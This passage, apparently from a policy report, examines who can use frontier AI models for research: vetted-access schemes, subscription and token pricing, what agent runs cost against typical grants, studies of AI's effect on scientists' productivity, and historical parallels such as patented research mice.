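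A large drug company already employs people for most of this. A five-person group at a small university may not, and the university's lawyers may object to the open-ended liability. An amateur such as Price, who used ChatGPT to settle a question posed by Erdős, could not apply without an organisation. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI describes a separate scheme that accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

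Vetting has also favoured Americans. In April 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, first to business customers in the United States. In September, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners.

Supporters of trusted access reply that it can start small and grow. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September, five months after the launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that vetted access can give an advantage to people who prevent and respond to biological threats. This is a good reason to prefer trusted access over withholding a model altogether, because a laboratory preparing for the next pandemic needs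 the blocked capabilities more than almost anyone.

Every additional user adds some risk. Suppose that each approved user has a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing the model or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one such failure is about 10% with 1,000 users and about 63% with 10,000. A scheme that reaches most of the world's biologists would therefore need much better vetting or monitoring than a small one to be equally safe, and stricter checks are hardest for small laboratories to pass.

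Open-weight models limit how long these restrictions can work. If they trail the frontier by four to six months in biology, as they do on Epoch AI's general index, one as capable as Fable 5 would appear between October and December 2026, though the lag in biology may well be longer. The American framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Once anyone can download a model that answers the questions Fable 5 refuses, those refusals will do little to stop an attacker but will still hinder scientists whose institutions allow only approved American models.

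## What frontier research use costs and who can pay

Most scientists who are allowed to use a frontier model still have to find the money for it. Asking one of the best models on sale a question costs a few cents, while a search like OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem costs millions of dollars. Most research use falls between the two, much of it near the cheap end.

### What the companies charge

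Subscriptions are usually the cheapest way to use a strong model regularly. In the United States, ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month and ChatGPT Plus $20, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists larger plans at $100, $200 and $500. Anthropic charges individuals $20 for Pro, $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025).

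Anthropic's $20 Pro plan does not cover Fable, so subscribers have to buy extra credits to use it. The free plan does not offer it at all. Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, so a scientist who wants it as a regular part of a plan pays $100 a month. Max and Ultra also include monthly API credits, worth $100 and $200 respectively, which reduce the effective price for anyone able to use them.

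Heavier users pay by the token. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same price for their best public models (OpenAI, *Flagship models*; Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*), and Google Cloud charges half as much for Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 |
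| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind (life sciences, vetted users only) | $10 | $50 |

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the predecessors of the first two models, cost $10 and $50. Prices can also rise. Google charges $0.75 and $3.75 for one of its small Flash models, and both prices will double on 1 January 2027.

### Why an agent costs more than a conversation

Providers charge separately for new input, recently stored (cached) input and output. Output includes the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. If a chemist asks GPT-6.2 Astra a 1,000-token question and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, she pays $0.008 for the input and $0.08 for the output, or about nine cents in total.

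Now suppose she has an agent analyse a set of spectra. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step it writes 500 tokens, such as a command to run a program, and receives 1,500 tokens of results. The model has to process the whole record again at every step, so after n steps it has read

20,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. For 100 steps that comes to 11.9 million tokens, although the agent has written only 50,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. A job of 200 steps would need 43.8 million input tokens, nearly four times as many.

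At the full input price, the 100-step job would cost about $97. Caching cuts this to about $9, because OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store new text and $0.40 per million each time the model processes it again. This modest job still costs about 100 times as much as the chemist's question.

Longer jobs and larger teams of AI helpers cost even more. Under its enterprise price list, OpenAI charges double the input price and 1.5 times the output price for most requests above 272,000 input tokens. It also charges for every helper an agent starts. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand helpers. At Astra's prices, a thousand helpers each doing a job like the chemist's would cost about $9,000.

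More efficient models lower costs somewhat. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But output makes up less than a quarter of the cost of the chemist's job, so halving the output would save her only about a dollar. She would save more by having the agent take fewer steps or by trimming the record it rereads.

### A subscriber's budget

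A scientist with one $200-a-month plan spends $2,400 a year, which can pay for serious work. In Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a pseudonymous blogger describes spending $1,300 on a mathematical result of his own. The money went on one Claude and one ChatGPT subscription, together $200 a month, and extra credits for the strongest models. One part took nine days of computing and another a week. He expected the Lean proof to take at least another month, and thought he had reached about the limit of what a consumer could do at home.

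Subscriptions cost far less per token than the API, but heavy users such as Gusev and Bernal Neira have to wait for their usage caps to reset. Researchers in a laboratory also can't share one large plan, because OpenAI prohibits sharing account credentials.

### A laboratory that runs agents every day

If each person in a group of five starts four jobs like the chemist's every working day, the group starts 4,400 jobs in a year of 220 working days.

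| How the laboratory pays | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Five premium ChatGPT Business seats, billed annually | $6,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol by the token | $9,700 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra by the token | $39,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra by the token, without caching | $428,000 |

OpenAI sells premium seats at $100 a month without the usual five-hour limit, but five seats still may not cover every job. The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from how the software is set up. A laboratory with a good programmer could run eleven times as many jobs for the same money as one that pays full price for everything its agents reread.

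Researchers pay less for work that can wait. Anthropic halves its token prices for batches of requests, and OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra if the user will wait up to two hours, or 40% for up to eight. These discounts are more useful for sorting the historian's 50,000 wartime letters than for running an agent, which must have each answer before it can take the next step. The historian's costs are low even without a discount. If each letter is 1,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens about it, sorting the whole collection at standard prices would cost $150 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $600 with Astra.

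### A large search

The Navier–Stokes run is at the top of the range. OpenAI reports using about 130 billion output tokens on that problem and about 300 billion on all the problems it tried in the same effort. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, or about $650 for each of the ten thousand agents. At GPT-6.2 Astra's lower price, the whole effort would cost $12 million and Navier–Stokes $5.2 million.

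These estimates could be well off in either direction. OpenAI used an unreleased model whose running costs nobody outside the company knows, and a more capable model may need more computing power per token. But list prices normally include a profit margin, so the company may have spent less than a customer would. Neither estimate includes input tokens. Input costs more than output in the chemist's job, though agents that spend most of their time reasoning produce much more output at each step. OpenAI's executives said that solving the problem had cost millions of dollars, which fits the lower estimate but is too vague to confirm it.

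The larger sum is the better guide for anyone planning a similar search, because OpenAI did not know in advance which problem its agents would solve and also paid for their work on problems they did not solve. Even the $15 million excludes the cost of training the model.

The Euler result from the same week was much cheaper. If its 100 or so agents worked for 50 hours and wrote at the average rate of the Navier–Stokes agents, they used roughly 740 million tokens, which would cost about $37,000 at Astra's list price. That is close to what the five-person laboratory would spend on Astra in a year, although no laboratory could have bought the model that OpenAI used.

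### What other results have cost

The science journalist Elise Cutts (2026) titled her article on the Navier–Stokes proof *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game*, a description that suits that run. Most of the other known costs are far lower. OpenAI said each of its ten August theorems cost under $2,000. Claude's August run on the Riemann hypothesis used 31 million tokens, which would cost $1,550 if all were output tokens at $50 per million. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems for $36.

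These figures cover only successful attempts, but scientists also pay for failed ones. If every attempt costs $2,000 and 9% produce a result, as in OpenAI's October release, the average cost per result is about $22,000. At the 45% success rate OpenAI had announced earlier, it would be about $4,400. A mathematician with a small budget can afford to try one promising problem but not to work through a long list as the companies do.

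Producing a formal proof can cost more than making the discovery. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used six billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 at $50 per million tokens, though much less if most of them were text that the agents reread.

Alpöge has not disclosed how much compute the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took. The Grey Enlightenment blogger guesses it took at least 1,000 times as much as his own project, which would cost $1.3 million or more at the rate he paid. He bases this mostly on the proof's great length and on how quickly it went from a draft to Lean, so the true figure could be very different.

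### Grants and stipends

Whether these sums are large depends on the field. The table compares them with some familiar sources of research funding, using standard amounts or upper limits from recent years.

| Source of money | Amount | One $200 plan for a year | The laboratory's Astra agents for a year | Navier–Stokes output at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation travel grant, for mathematicians in the US | $8,400 a year | 29% | 4.6 times | 770 times |
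| British Academy/Leverhulme small grant, for social sciences and humanities | £10,000 in total (about $13,000) | 18% | 3 times | 500 times |
| US National Institutes of Health modular budget, for biomedical research | $250,000 a year, before overheads | 1% | 16% | 26 times |
| US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, a doctoral stipend | $37,000 a year | 6% | 1.05 times | 180 times |
| International Foundation for Science grant, for early-career scientists in poorer countries | $15,000 in total | 16% | 2.6 times | 430 times |

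For a biomedical laboratory, $39,000 is a substantial but familiar expense, comparable to what it might spend on sequencing or reagents. A mathematician may only ever have had a budget for travel and people. Frontier models have produced their most striking results in mathematics, but many mathematicians have little money they could redirect to tokens. Larger grants exist in every field. A European Research Council starting grant, for example, provides up to €1.5 million over five years, mostly for salaries. The full amount would cover only about a quarter of the Navier–Stokes estimate.

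A year of daily agent work costs slightly more than a doctoral student's stipend. A professor could not simply exchange one for the other, because a student also costs the university tuition and overheads, and learns to do research. But in a group with a fixed budget, money spent on one is now unavailable for the other.

The small social science grant covers more work than the table suggests, because its holder is more likely to be sorting documents or interviews than running agents all day. Sorting the historian's 50,000 letters with Sol would use about 1% of the grant. Cost is a serious obstacle mainly for people who need long reasoning, many parallel attempts or the strongest model.

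Scientists in poorer countries often have less research funding. Sub-Saharan Africa spends about 0.5% of its economic output on research, against a world average of about 1.8%, according to UNESCO's 2021 science report. An early-career scientist there who wins a $15,000 grant may need it to cover equipment and fieldwork for two or three years. A $200-a-month subscription would take almost half of the grant over three years.

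### Subscription prices and local incomes

Many researchers pay for subscriptions themselves, and the same price takes up a different share of income in different countries. The World Bank groups countries by average national income per person, and the comparison here uses its limits for the year from July 2025. Each row takes a country at the top of its income group, so a plan costs a larger share of average income in the group's other countries.

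| Country at the top of its group | Average income | $8 plan | $20 plan | $100 plan | $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | $1,135 | 8% | 21% | 106% | 211% |
| Lower-middle-income | $4,495 | 2% | 5% | 27% | 53% |
| Upper-middle-income | $13,935 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 9% | 17% |

By these averages, a $20 plan costs less than 2% of income in every high-income country, a less severe result than *Artificial Intelligence for the few* found. Scientists also tend to earn more than their country's average, especially in the poorest countries. But the $100 plan that includes Fable would be a heavy expense for a university lecturer in most low- and lower-middle-income countries.

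The companies do little to adjust for this. OpenAI sets a local price for ChatGPT Go in some markets. Anthropic has no standing discounts on individual plans and offers nonprofit discounts only on Team and Enterprise plans, according to its *What is the Max plan?*. Companies also run free and discounted programmes for researchers, but scientists have to qualify.

### Rules, payments and skills

A scientist with enough grant money may still be unable to spend it on a model. US federal rules let a grant pay directly for costs that are reasonable and that the university can assign to the project. A bill for the tokens used in one analysis meets that test fairly easily. A chatbot subscription that a professor uses for two grants, teaching and email is harder to justify, and the university may treat it as part of the general overheads that the grant has already paid for. Paying by the token can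 therefore be easier to charge to a grant but more expensive, because subscriptions are cheaper per token.

Many universities prefer to pay suppliers on invoice. Anthropic accepts only credit cards for its individual and Team plans, and invoices only Enterprise customers who buy an annual contract through its sales staff. A researcher who wants one Max plan may therefore have to use her own card and hope the university reimburses her. OpenAI bills its Pro plans monthly and does not let customers pay several months in advance, so a research group cannot use money left at the end of one financial year to cover the next.

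Data rules can lead a small group to take out a contract it would not otherwise need. Anthropic may train its models on individual subscribers' conversations unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on those of Team and Enterprise customers. A university that requires this default effectively rules out the individual plans. OpenAI's comparable Business plan is for groups of two to 200, which excludes a researcher working alone.

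Paying is harder still in countries where people have limited access to dollars. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go* states that the company bills in US dollars except in a limited set of countries, where it accepts local currency. Subscribers elsewhere need a card that works abroad, and they pay more if their currency falls. In 2022, several Nigerian banks cut their customers' foreign card spending to $20 a month. That would have covered one basic subscription and no other foreign purchases that month. Banks there have since relaxed these limits.

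Funding does not help researchers in countries where a company does not offer its service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists China, Russia or Iran among its supported countries. Chinese researchers have strong domestic open-weight models, so they lose less than an Iranian group without the hardware to run one.

Surveys suggest that many scientists meet other obstacles before price. When *Nature* surveyed more than 1,600 researchers in 2023, about half said that barriers kept them from developing or using AI as much as they would like. Those who studied AI were most concerned about computing resources, funding and data, while scientists who used AI in other fields worried more about a shortage of skilled people and training. In a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley, almost two-thirds of nearly 5,000 researchers said that a lack of guidance and training held back their use of AI.

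Those answers fit the budgets above. Training a researcher costs little compared with a year of tokens, and a researcher who has never set up an agent has little reason to complain about what agents cost. But both surveys took place before OpenAI introduced its first $200 plan, when most scientists who used a chatbot wanted help with writing, code or reading. The surveys probably understate how often cost is now the obstacle, particularly in mathematics and theoretical physics, where some researchers now use up a week's allowance in a few days.

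## Whether AI use makes scientists more productive, and which ones

Unequal access to AI holds science back only if AI helps scientists do more or better research. Several large studies have compared scientists who use AI with those who don't, and nearly all find that users publish more. It is much harder to show that AI is the reason, because few scientists report whether they use it, and those who adopt it may differ from the rest to begin with.

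### Two large studies

The best-known estimate comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). Nobody had recorded which authors used a language model, so the researchers inferred it from the text. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted which words became more or less common, and flagged later abstracts with the same pattern. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of their first flagged abstract.

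Compared with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts, adopters increased their output by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gain varied with authors' backgrounds, which the researchers guessed from names and institutions. On SSRN, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 89%, while authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained 46%. On arXiv, the figures were 43% and 24%. One would expect this pattern if the models mostly saved people time on writing in English.

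*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) examines AI as a research method rather than a writing aid. The team identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million (0.75%) published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. Most used older techniques, such as neural networks trained for a single task, rather than chatbots. Scientists who had published papers that used AI produced about three times as many papers a year as those who had not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The junior scientists among them became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. As a group, however, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics.

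### Why productive scientists look like AI users

A scientist with many projects, good funding and capable assistants may try new tools early, and would have published more than her colleagues anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem, called selection, by comparing people with similar records, but they cannot match people on ambition or on a promising project that has not yet produced a paper.

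The way a study identifies AI users can make the problem worse. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found such a fault in the *Science* paper. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of the n papers an author posts in a month is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which rises with n. Authors therefore tend to "adopt" AI in a busy month. The month before adoption tends to be a quiet one, because by definition it contains no flagged paper. Afterwards output returns to normal, which looks like an increase even if the flag means nothing. In the simplest version of their model, output appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p). A detector that flagged one paper in five at random would show a 25% gain from nothing.

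Renault and his co-authors then repeated the analysis on real arXiv data with meaningless flags. When they flagged abstracts for containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper", the apparent effect was as large as when they used an AI detector. Flagging abstracts at random also produced most of the effect.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the distortion exists but argued that it explains only part of the increase, and they re-estimated the effect in several ways that avoid the distortion or account for it.

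| Method | Estimated increase in output |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Output in early 2024 compared with early 2022, for authors flagged in 2023 | 17–25% |
| Increase beyond what random flags produce at the detector's own rate | 13–20% |
| Comparison group that includes authors who adopt later | 7% |

The before-and-after method has no comparison group, so its estimate would include any general rise in posting between 2022 and 2024. The 7% figure is probably too low, because if AI helps, the later adopters in the comparison group soon benefit too, which shrinks the difference. When the researchers applied both methods to data from before ChatGPT, they found no effect. The link between AI use and output therefore looks real but much weaker than the original headline figures suggested. Kusumegi and his co-authors do not claim that the link is causal. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review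 Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that nobody has established how much of it is causal or how far it extends across fields.

The *Nature* study is open to a similar objection, because it counts a scientist as an AI user after a single AI paper. If AI papers were distributed among scientists at random, at their overall rate of 0.75%, a scientist with 10 papers would have about a 7% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers about a 20% chance. Users would then be more prolific than non-users even if AI had no effect on productivity. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for users when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

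More recent data cover peer-reviewed articles. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025, updated October 2026), Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch searched for 12 words whose use had at least tripled since 2021. They found 53,709 social scientists who used these words more often in titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before, and matched each to a researcher with a very similar publication record from 2019 to 2022 whose writing showed no such change. The two groups had published at the same rate before ChatGPT, but the AI-assisted writers then published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The average researcher in the sample published 0.64 papers in 2022, so the 2025 increase is roughly one extra paper every two years.

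Other definitions of a user gave increases of 52% to 88% for 2025. But an author who publishes five papers after 2022 has more chances to use one of the 12 words than an author who publishes one. High output may again be causing authors to be classified as users, which would produce a gap only after 2022, just as a real effect would. The study is stronger evidence of some increase in output among users than of the 72% figure.

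### Whether the extra papers are any good

Complex prose used to be a weak sign of a strong paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among preprints written without AI, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted preprints, those with more complex prose were less likely to. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference in 2024. A model can make any argument sound sophisticated, so editors can no longer use polish as a quick test of quality. The researchers fear that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt many of the people AI has helped.

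The social science data are more encouraging. The average prestige of the journals AI-assisted writers published in rose by about 1%, and their output in the top 5% of journals grew even faster than their output elsewhere. The prestige of each author's best journal in a year rose by 5%, while that of the worst fell by 3%. Filimonovic and colleagues attribute most of that decline to volume, since someone who publishes more papers will usually have a wider gap between their best and worst journals.

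On this evidence, AI-assisted writers publish more papers of about the same standard. That is useful, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery, because it gives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a routine case study.

### Whether AI narrows science

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on related subjects lie close together. In samples of equal size, papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than other papers. The researchers also looked at groups of papers that cited the same earlier paper. When the earlier paper used AI, the papers citing it were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many teams were working on the same popular problem without engaging with one another. The best explanation the researchers found was that scientists use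 AI where data are plentiful. Questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, may therefore get less attention.

If chatbots were making science as a whole less diverse, this should be visible in the full literature. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much randomly chosen pairs differed in vocabulary. Mathematics and physics did not become less diverse after 2022. Computer science had been narrowing since well before ChatGPT, and the narrowing has recently slowed slightly. In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to become alike much faster after 2022, but most of this apparent change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases on topics such as licensing and authors' contributions.

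The two studies are compatible. If fewer than 1% of papers use AI as a method, those papers can cluster without noticeably changing the average for science. Bekkerman and colleagues' measure could also miss a modest change, because nearly all pairs of papers have so little in common that they score close to the maximum.

Language models may even widen what scientists read. Microsoft added GPT-4 to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, after the change, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often and read slightly newer and less-cited work, relative to people who came through Google. So far there is little reason to think chatbots have narrowed science. But all of these data end in 2025 or earlier, before companies began running agents on hundreds of open problems at a time.

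### Experiments with AI access

A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem because chance decides who gets the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest such experiment in science, randomly divided 31,020 arXiv preprints from the first half of 2024 into two groups. Authors in one group received an email with a link to AI-generated feedback on their paper, including a critical review and a grammar check. Those in the other group received nothing.

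Over the next month, the first group posted 0.044 revisions per paper and the second 0.039, a difference of about 13%, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. Wang and colleagues found a statistically significant effect only among authors with fewer advantages. The increase was about 20% for papers with no author in an English-speaking country, 19% for early-career authors, and 20% for those with a lower h-index, a measure based on how many well-cited papers a person has written. This does not prove that authors with more advantages responded differently, because the estimates for both kinds of author are imprecise.

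The feedback seems to have led some people to use AI more in their writing. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI, the estimated AI-written share of new papers over the following year was 15.0% for those who got the feedback and 14.2% for the rest. If one email can change habits a little, some scientists had probably held off using AI only because they had never seen it do anything useful for them.

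The experiment shows that AI feedback prompted revisions, but the revisions did not necessarily improve the papers. The comparison group got no email, so some authors may also have revised because being emailed reminded them of their paper.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023 created a natural experiment because it restricted access for some people and not others. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools to get round the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated a much smaller immediate fall of 8.7%. Some of the loss may have come from the time people spent trying to regain access. Neither study covers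 scientists, although many scientists write code in their work.

The largest gap in this evidence is in laboratory science. A 2024 working paper reported that a company had introduced an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists at a materials science laboratory in random order, with large gains for the best of them. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or the findings. People still cite the paper, but it cannot count as evidence, and no study of comparable scale has replaced it. The estimate of AlphaFold 2's effect on laboratory work also suffers from selection bias.

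### ChatGPT use in countries without legal access

In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) found more signs of ChatGPT in papers from China and other countries where OpenAI does not offer it than in papers from elsewhere, which suggests that formal barriers did not keep scientists from using it. They trained a detector on abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them, and applied it to preprints in fields including computing, physics, biology and medicine. By August 2023, it found signs of ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with legal access.

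Chinese scientists were probably not using a local chatbot instead. The difference appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023. People had quickly started selling workarounds such as approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers.

The ban might still have reduced use if Chinese scientists had an unusually strong need for help with English, which would have hidden the ban's effect. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was again slightly higher in those without legal access. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but China accounts for over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries, and nobody can observe how much its scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been legal.

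Their study also suggests that the excluded scientists might have lost little. Using ChatGPT was associated with slightly more views and downloads for biology and medical preprints, but the researchers found no significant gain in citations or in the standing of the journals that published them.

Scientists could easily get round a ban in 2023 because they needed only occasional use of a cheap or free chatbot. Running agents for days requires a paid account with high limits, which a company can more easily notice and close. OpenAI stepped up its blocking of unsupported countries in July 2024. Trusted access schemes are even harder to get round. For light use, formal barriers seem to have mattered less than demand, but they probably matter more for the heavy use that has produced the results of 2026.

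### Levelling or widening

People disagree about which scientists will gain most from AI. One prediction is that it will narrow the gaps between scientists by supplying skills that some of them lack. In Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026), an anonymous mathematician in the United States compares a graduate student in an active group, with a prominent adviser and frequent visitors, to one working alone on a less fashionable topic. The first student always has someone to explain a technique or suggest a problem. AI can give the second some of that help at any hour, and can answer elementary questions that the student might be embarrassed to ask a colleague. The mathematician concedes that AI will not supply funding or a good mentor's judgement, and that richer groups could use stronger systems to extend their lead.

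The rival prediction is that AI mostly benefits people who already have expertise, laboratories and budgets. Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that the benefits of AI in science remain concentrated because few institutions have the necessary computing power, data and mix of skills. They cite an estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power for complex AI work, while the rest rely on limited free tools.

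The evidence on writing suggests that AI narrows the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged scientists. Authors who work far from the English-speaking world gained more in both the preprint and the social science studies, and early-career researchers also gained more in the latter. Adoption follows the same pattern. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that after ChatGPT's release, the AI-written share of papers rose by 6.6 percentage points where the first author worked in a non-English-speaking country and by 4.6 points elsewhere.

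However, a larger percentage gain does not always narrow the gap in the number of papers. Suppose one author posts one paper a year and another posts three, and their output rises by 89% and 46% respectively, the increases in the SSRN estimates. The ratio between them falls from 3 to 2.3, but the difference grows from 2 papers a year to 2.5, so a hiring committee that counts papers might see no levelling.

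The evidence is easiest to sort using three categories from *Fault Lines*, Eads and Dokshin's paper on AI in quantitative social science: access to AI, use (what people do with it), and returns (the recognition and resources they get as a result). Scientists with the same subscription may use it very differently, and even those who use it in the same way may get different rewards.

Eads and Dokshin cite research showing that women are about 25% less likely than men to use AI across many occupations, partly because they expect colleagues to judge them more harshly for using it. They also cite a finding that men's output on SSRN grew 6.4% more than women's after ChatGPT's release. But Filimonovic and colleagues found similar gains for men and women who used AI in their writing. If both results are right, the gap in output growth comes mainly from fewer women using AI, and free subscriptions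 alone would not close it.

Scientists use the same AI products unevenly. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reports that about 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics in the summer of 2026, sending an average of six or seven messages each. Among researchers in the top fifth of AI use within their field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that the company estimated would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% among other researchers in the same field. The heaviest users also sent more requests overall, so the difference in the total amount of long work they gave to AI was even larger. The figures don't measure what people achieved, and scientists with harder problems may have more reason to use AI heavily.

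Returns are the hardest of the three to equalise. Eads and Dokshin cite evidence that Western authors have gained more recognition from using AI than scientists elsewhere, who adopted it at similar or higher rates. Small advantages can also compound. In a Dutch study they describe, early-career researchers who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed. If AI helps everyone publish more, universities may raise the number of papers they expect, which would hurt people with heavy teaching loads or children to look after.

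Both predictions can be right about different tasks. A scientist with weak English can use a corrected sentence straight away, so AI helps her more than it helps a fluent colleague. But someone has to check a 40-page proof or spend months testing a suggested molecule in a laboratory, so AI is more useful to people who can do this. Specialists obtained the minimum spanning tree result, though Price's solution to an Erdős problem shows that outsiders can succeed too. As scientists move from polishing text to running agents, expertise and budgets will probably matter more, but no large study has tested this yet.

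### AI use is not the same as frontier access

None of these studies isolates the effect of access to a frontier model. They compare scientists who use AI with scientists who do not, and most lack data on which model each scientist used or how much they spent on it. The *Science* data end in June 2024, before companies sold reasoning models. Wang and colleagues gave every author in the treated group the same kind of feedback, so their experiment did not measure what a better model would have added. OpenAI separates heavy users from light ones in its figures but does not track their research.

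The estimates could therefore overstate or understate the effect of unequal access to the strongest models. Someone who wants help with English may get nearly all of the benefit from a free chatbot, and would lose almost nothing by not having a stronger model. But an average gain of 7% or 25% in papers written with older models doesn't show how much a mathematician working on an open problem would gain from having a model that can solve it instead of one that can't.

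Measuring that difference would require randomly assigning different models or budgets to comparable researchers, then having experts judge the work without knowing which model or budget each researcher had. A company could do this fairly cheaply whenever more qualified researchers apply for free access than it has places. It could choose among them by lottery and follow both those who got access and those who didn't for a few years.

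## What happened when access to earlier research tools changed

Long before AI, scientists depended on tools that others controlled. Companies and governments have restricted and later opened access to laboratory mice, gene sequences, satellite images and computer networks. Economists have studied these changes as natural experiments. In most cases, scientists did not choose when their access changed, which removes some of the bias that affects studies of who adopts AI.

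Most of this research uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a tool becomes easier to get, and papers using it rise from 10 to 16 a year. Over the same period, papers using a similar tool whose terms did not change rise from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 papers a year. The estimate is right only if both kinds of paper would have increased by the same amount had access not changed.

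### Permission to use mice and genes

In the 1980s biologists learned to engineer mice with chosen genetic changes, which made it much easier to study cancer and other diseases. Knock-out methods delete a gene, Oncomouse methods insert genes that make the animal prone to a disease, and Cre-lox methods switch off a gene in one tissue or organ. Patents covered all three. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, but the chemical company DuPont controlled the other two technologies and enforced its rights. Its licence required academics to report their progress every year, limited their freedom to share mice with colleagues and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting product. Very few universities signed, and some researchers used the mice anyway, risking a lawsuit.

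The US National Institutes of Health negotiated an end to these terms for academics, in July 1998 for Cre-lox mice and a year later for Oncomice. Researchers could then order the animals with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked 2,171 types of mouse to the papers that first described them and counted how often later papers cited those papers. DuPont's patents covered 130 of these types. The rest were knock-out mice or natural mutants, whose terms had stayed the same. After the agreements, annual citations to the papers describing the DuPont mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years after an adjustment period to 43% later.

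Much of the increase came from senior authors who had never cited a given mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had cited it could have been chance. The citing papers also covered new subjects, with a 26% rise in the number of keywords that had never appeared in connection with a given mouse. In the version of the study published in 2016, Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, so easier access did not seem to discourage it.

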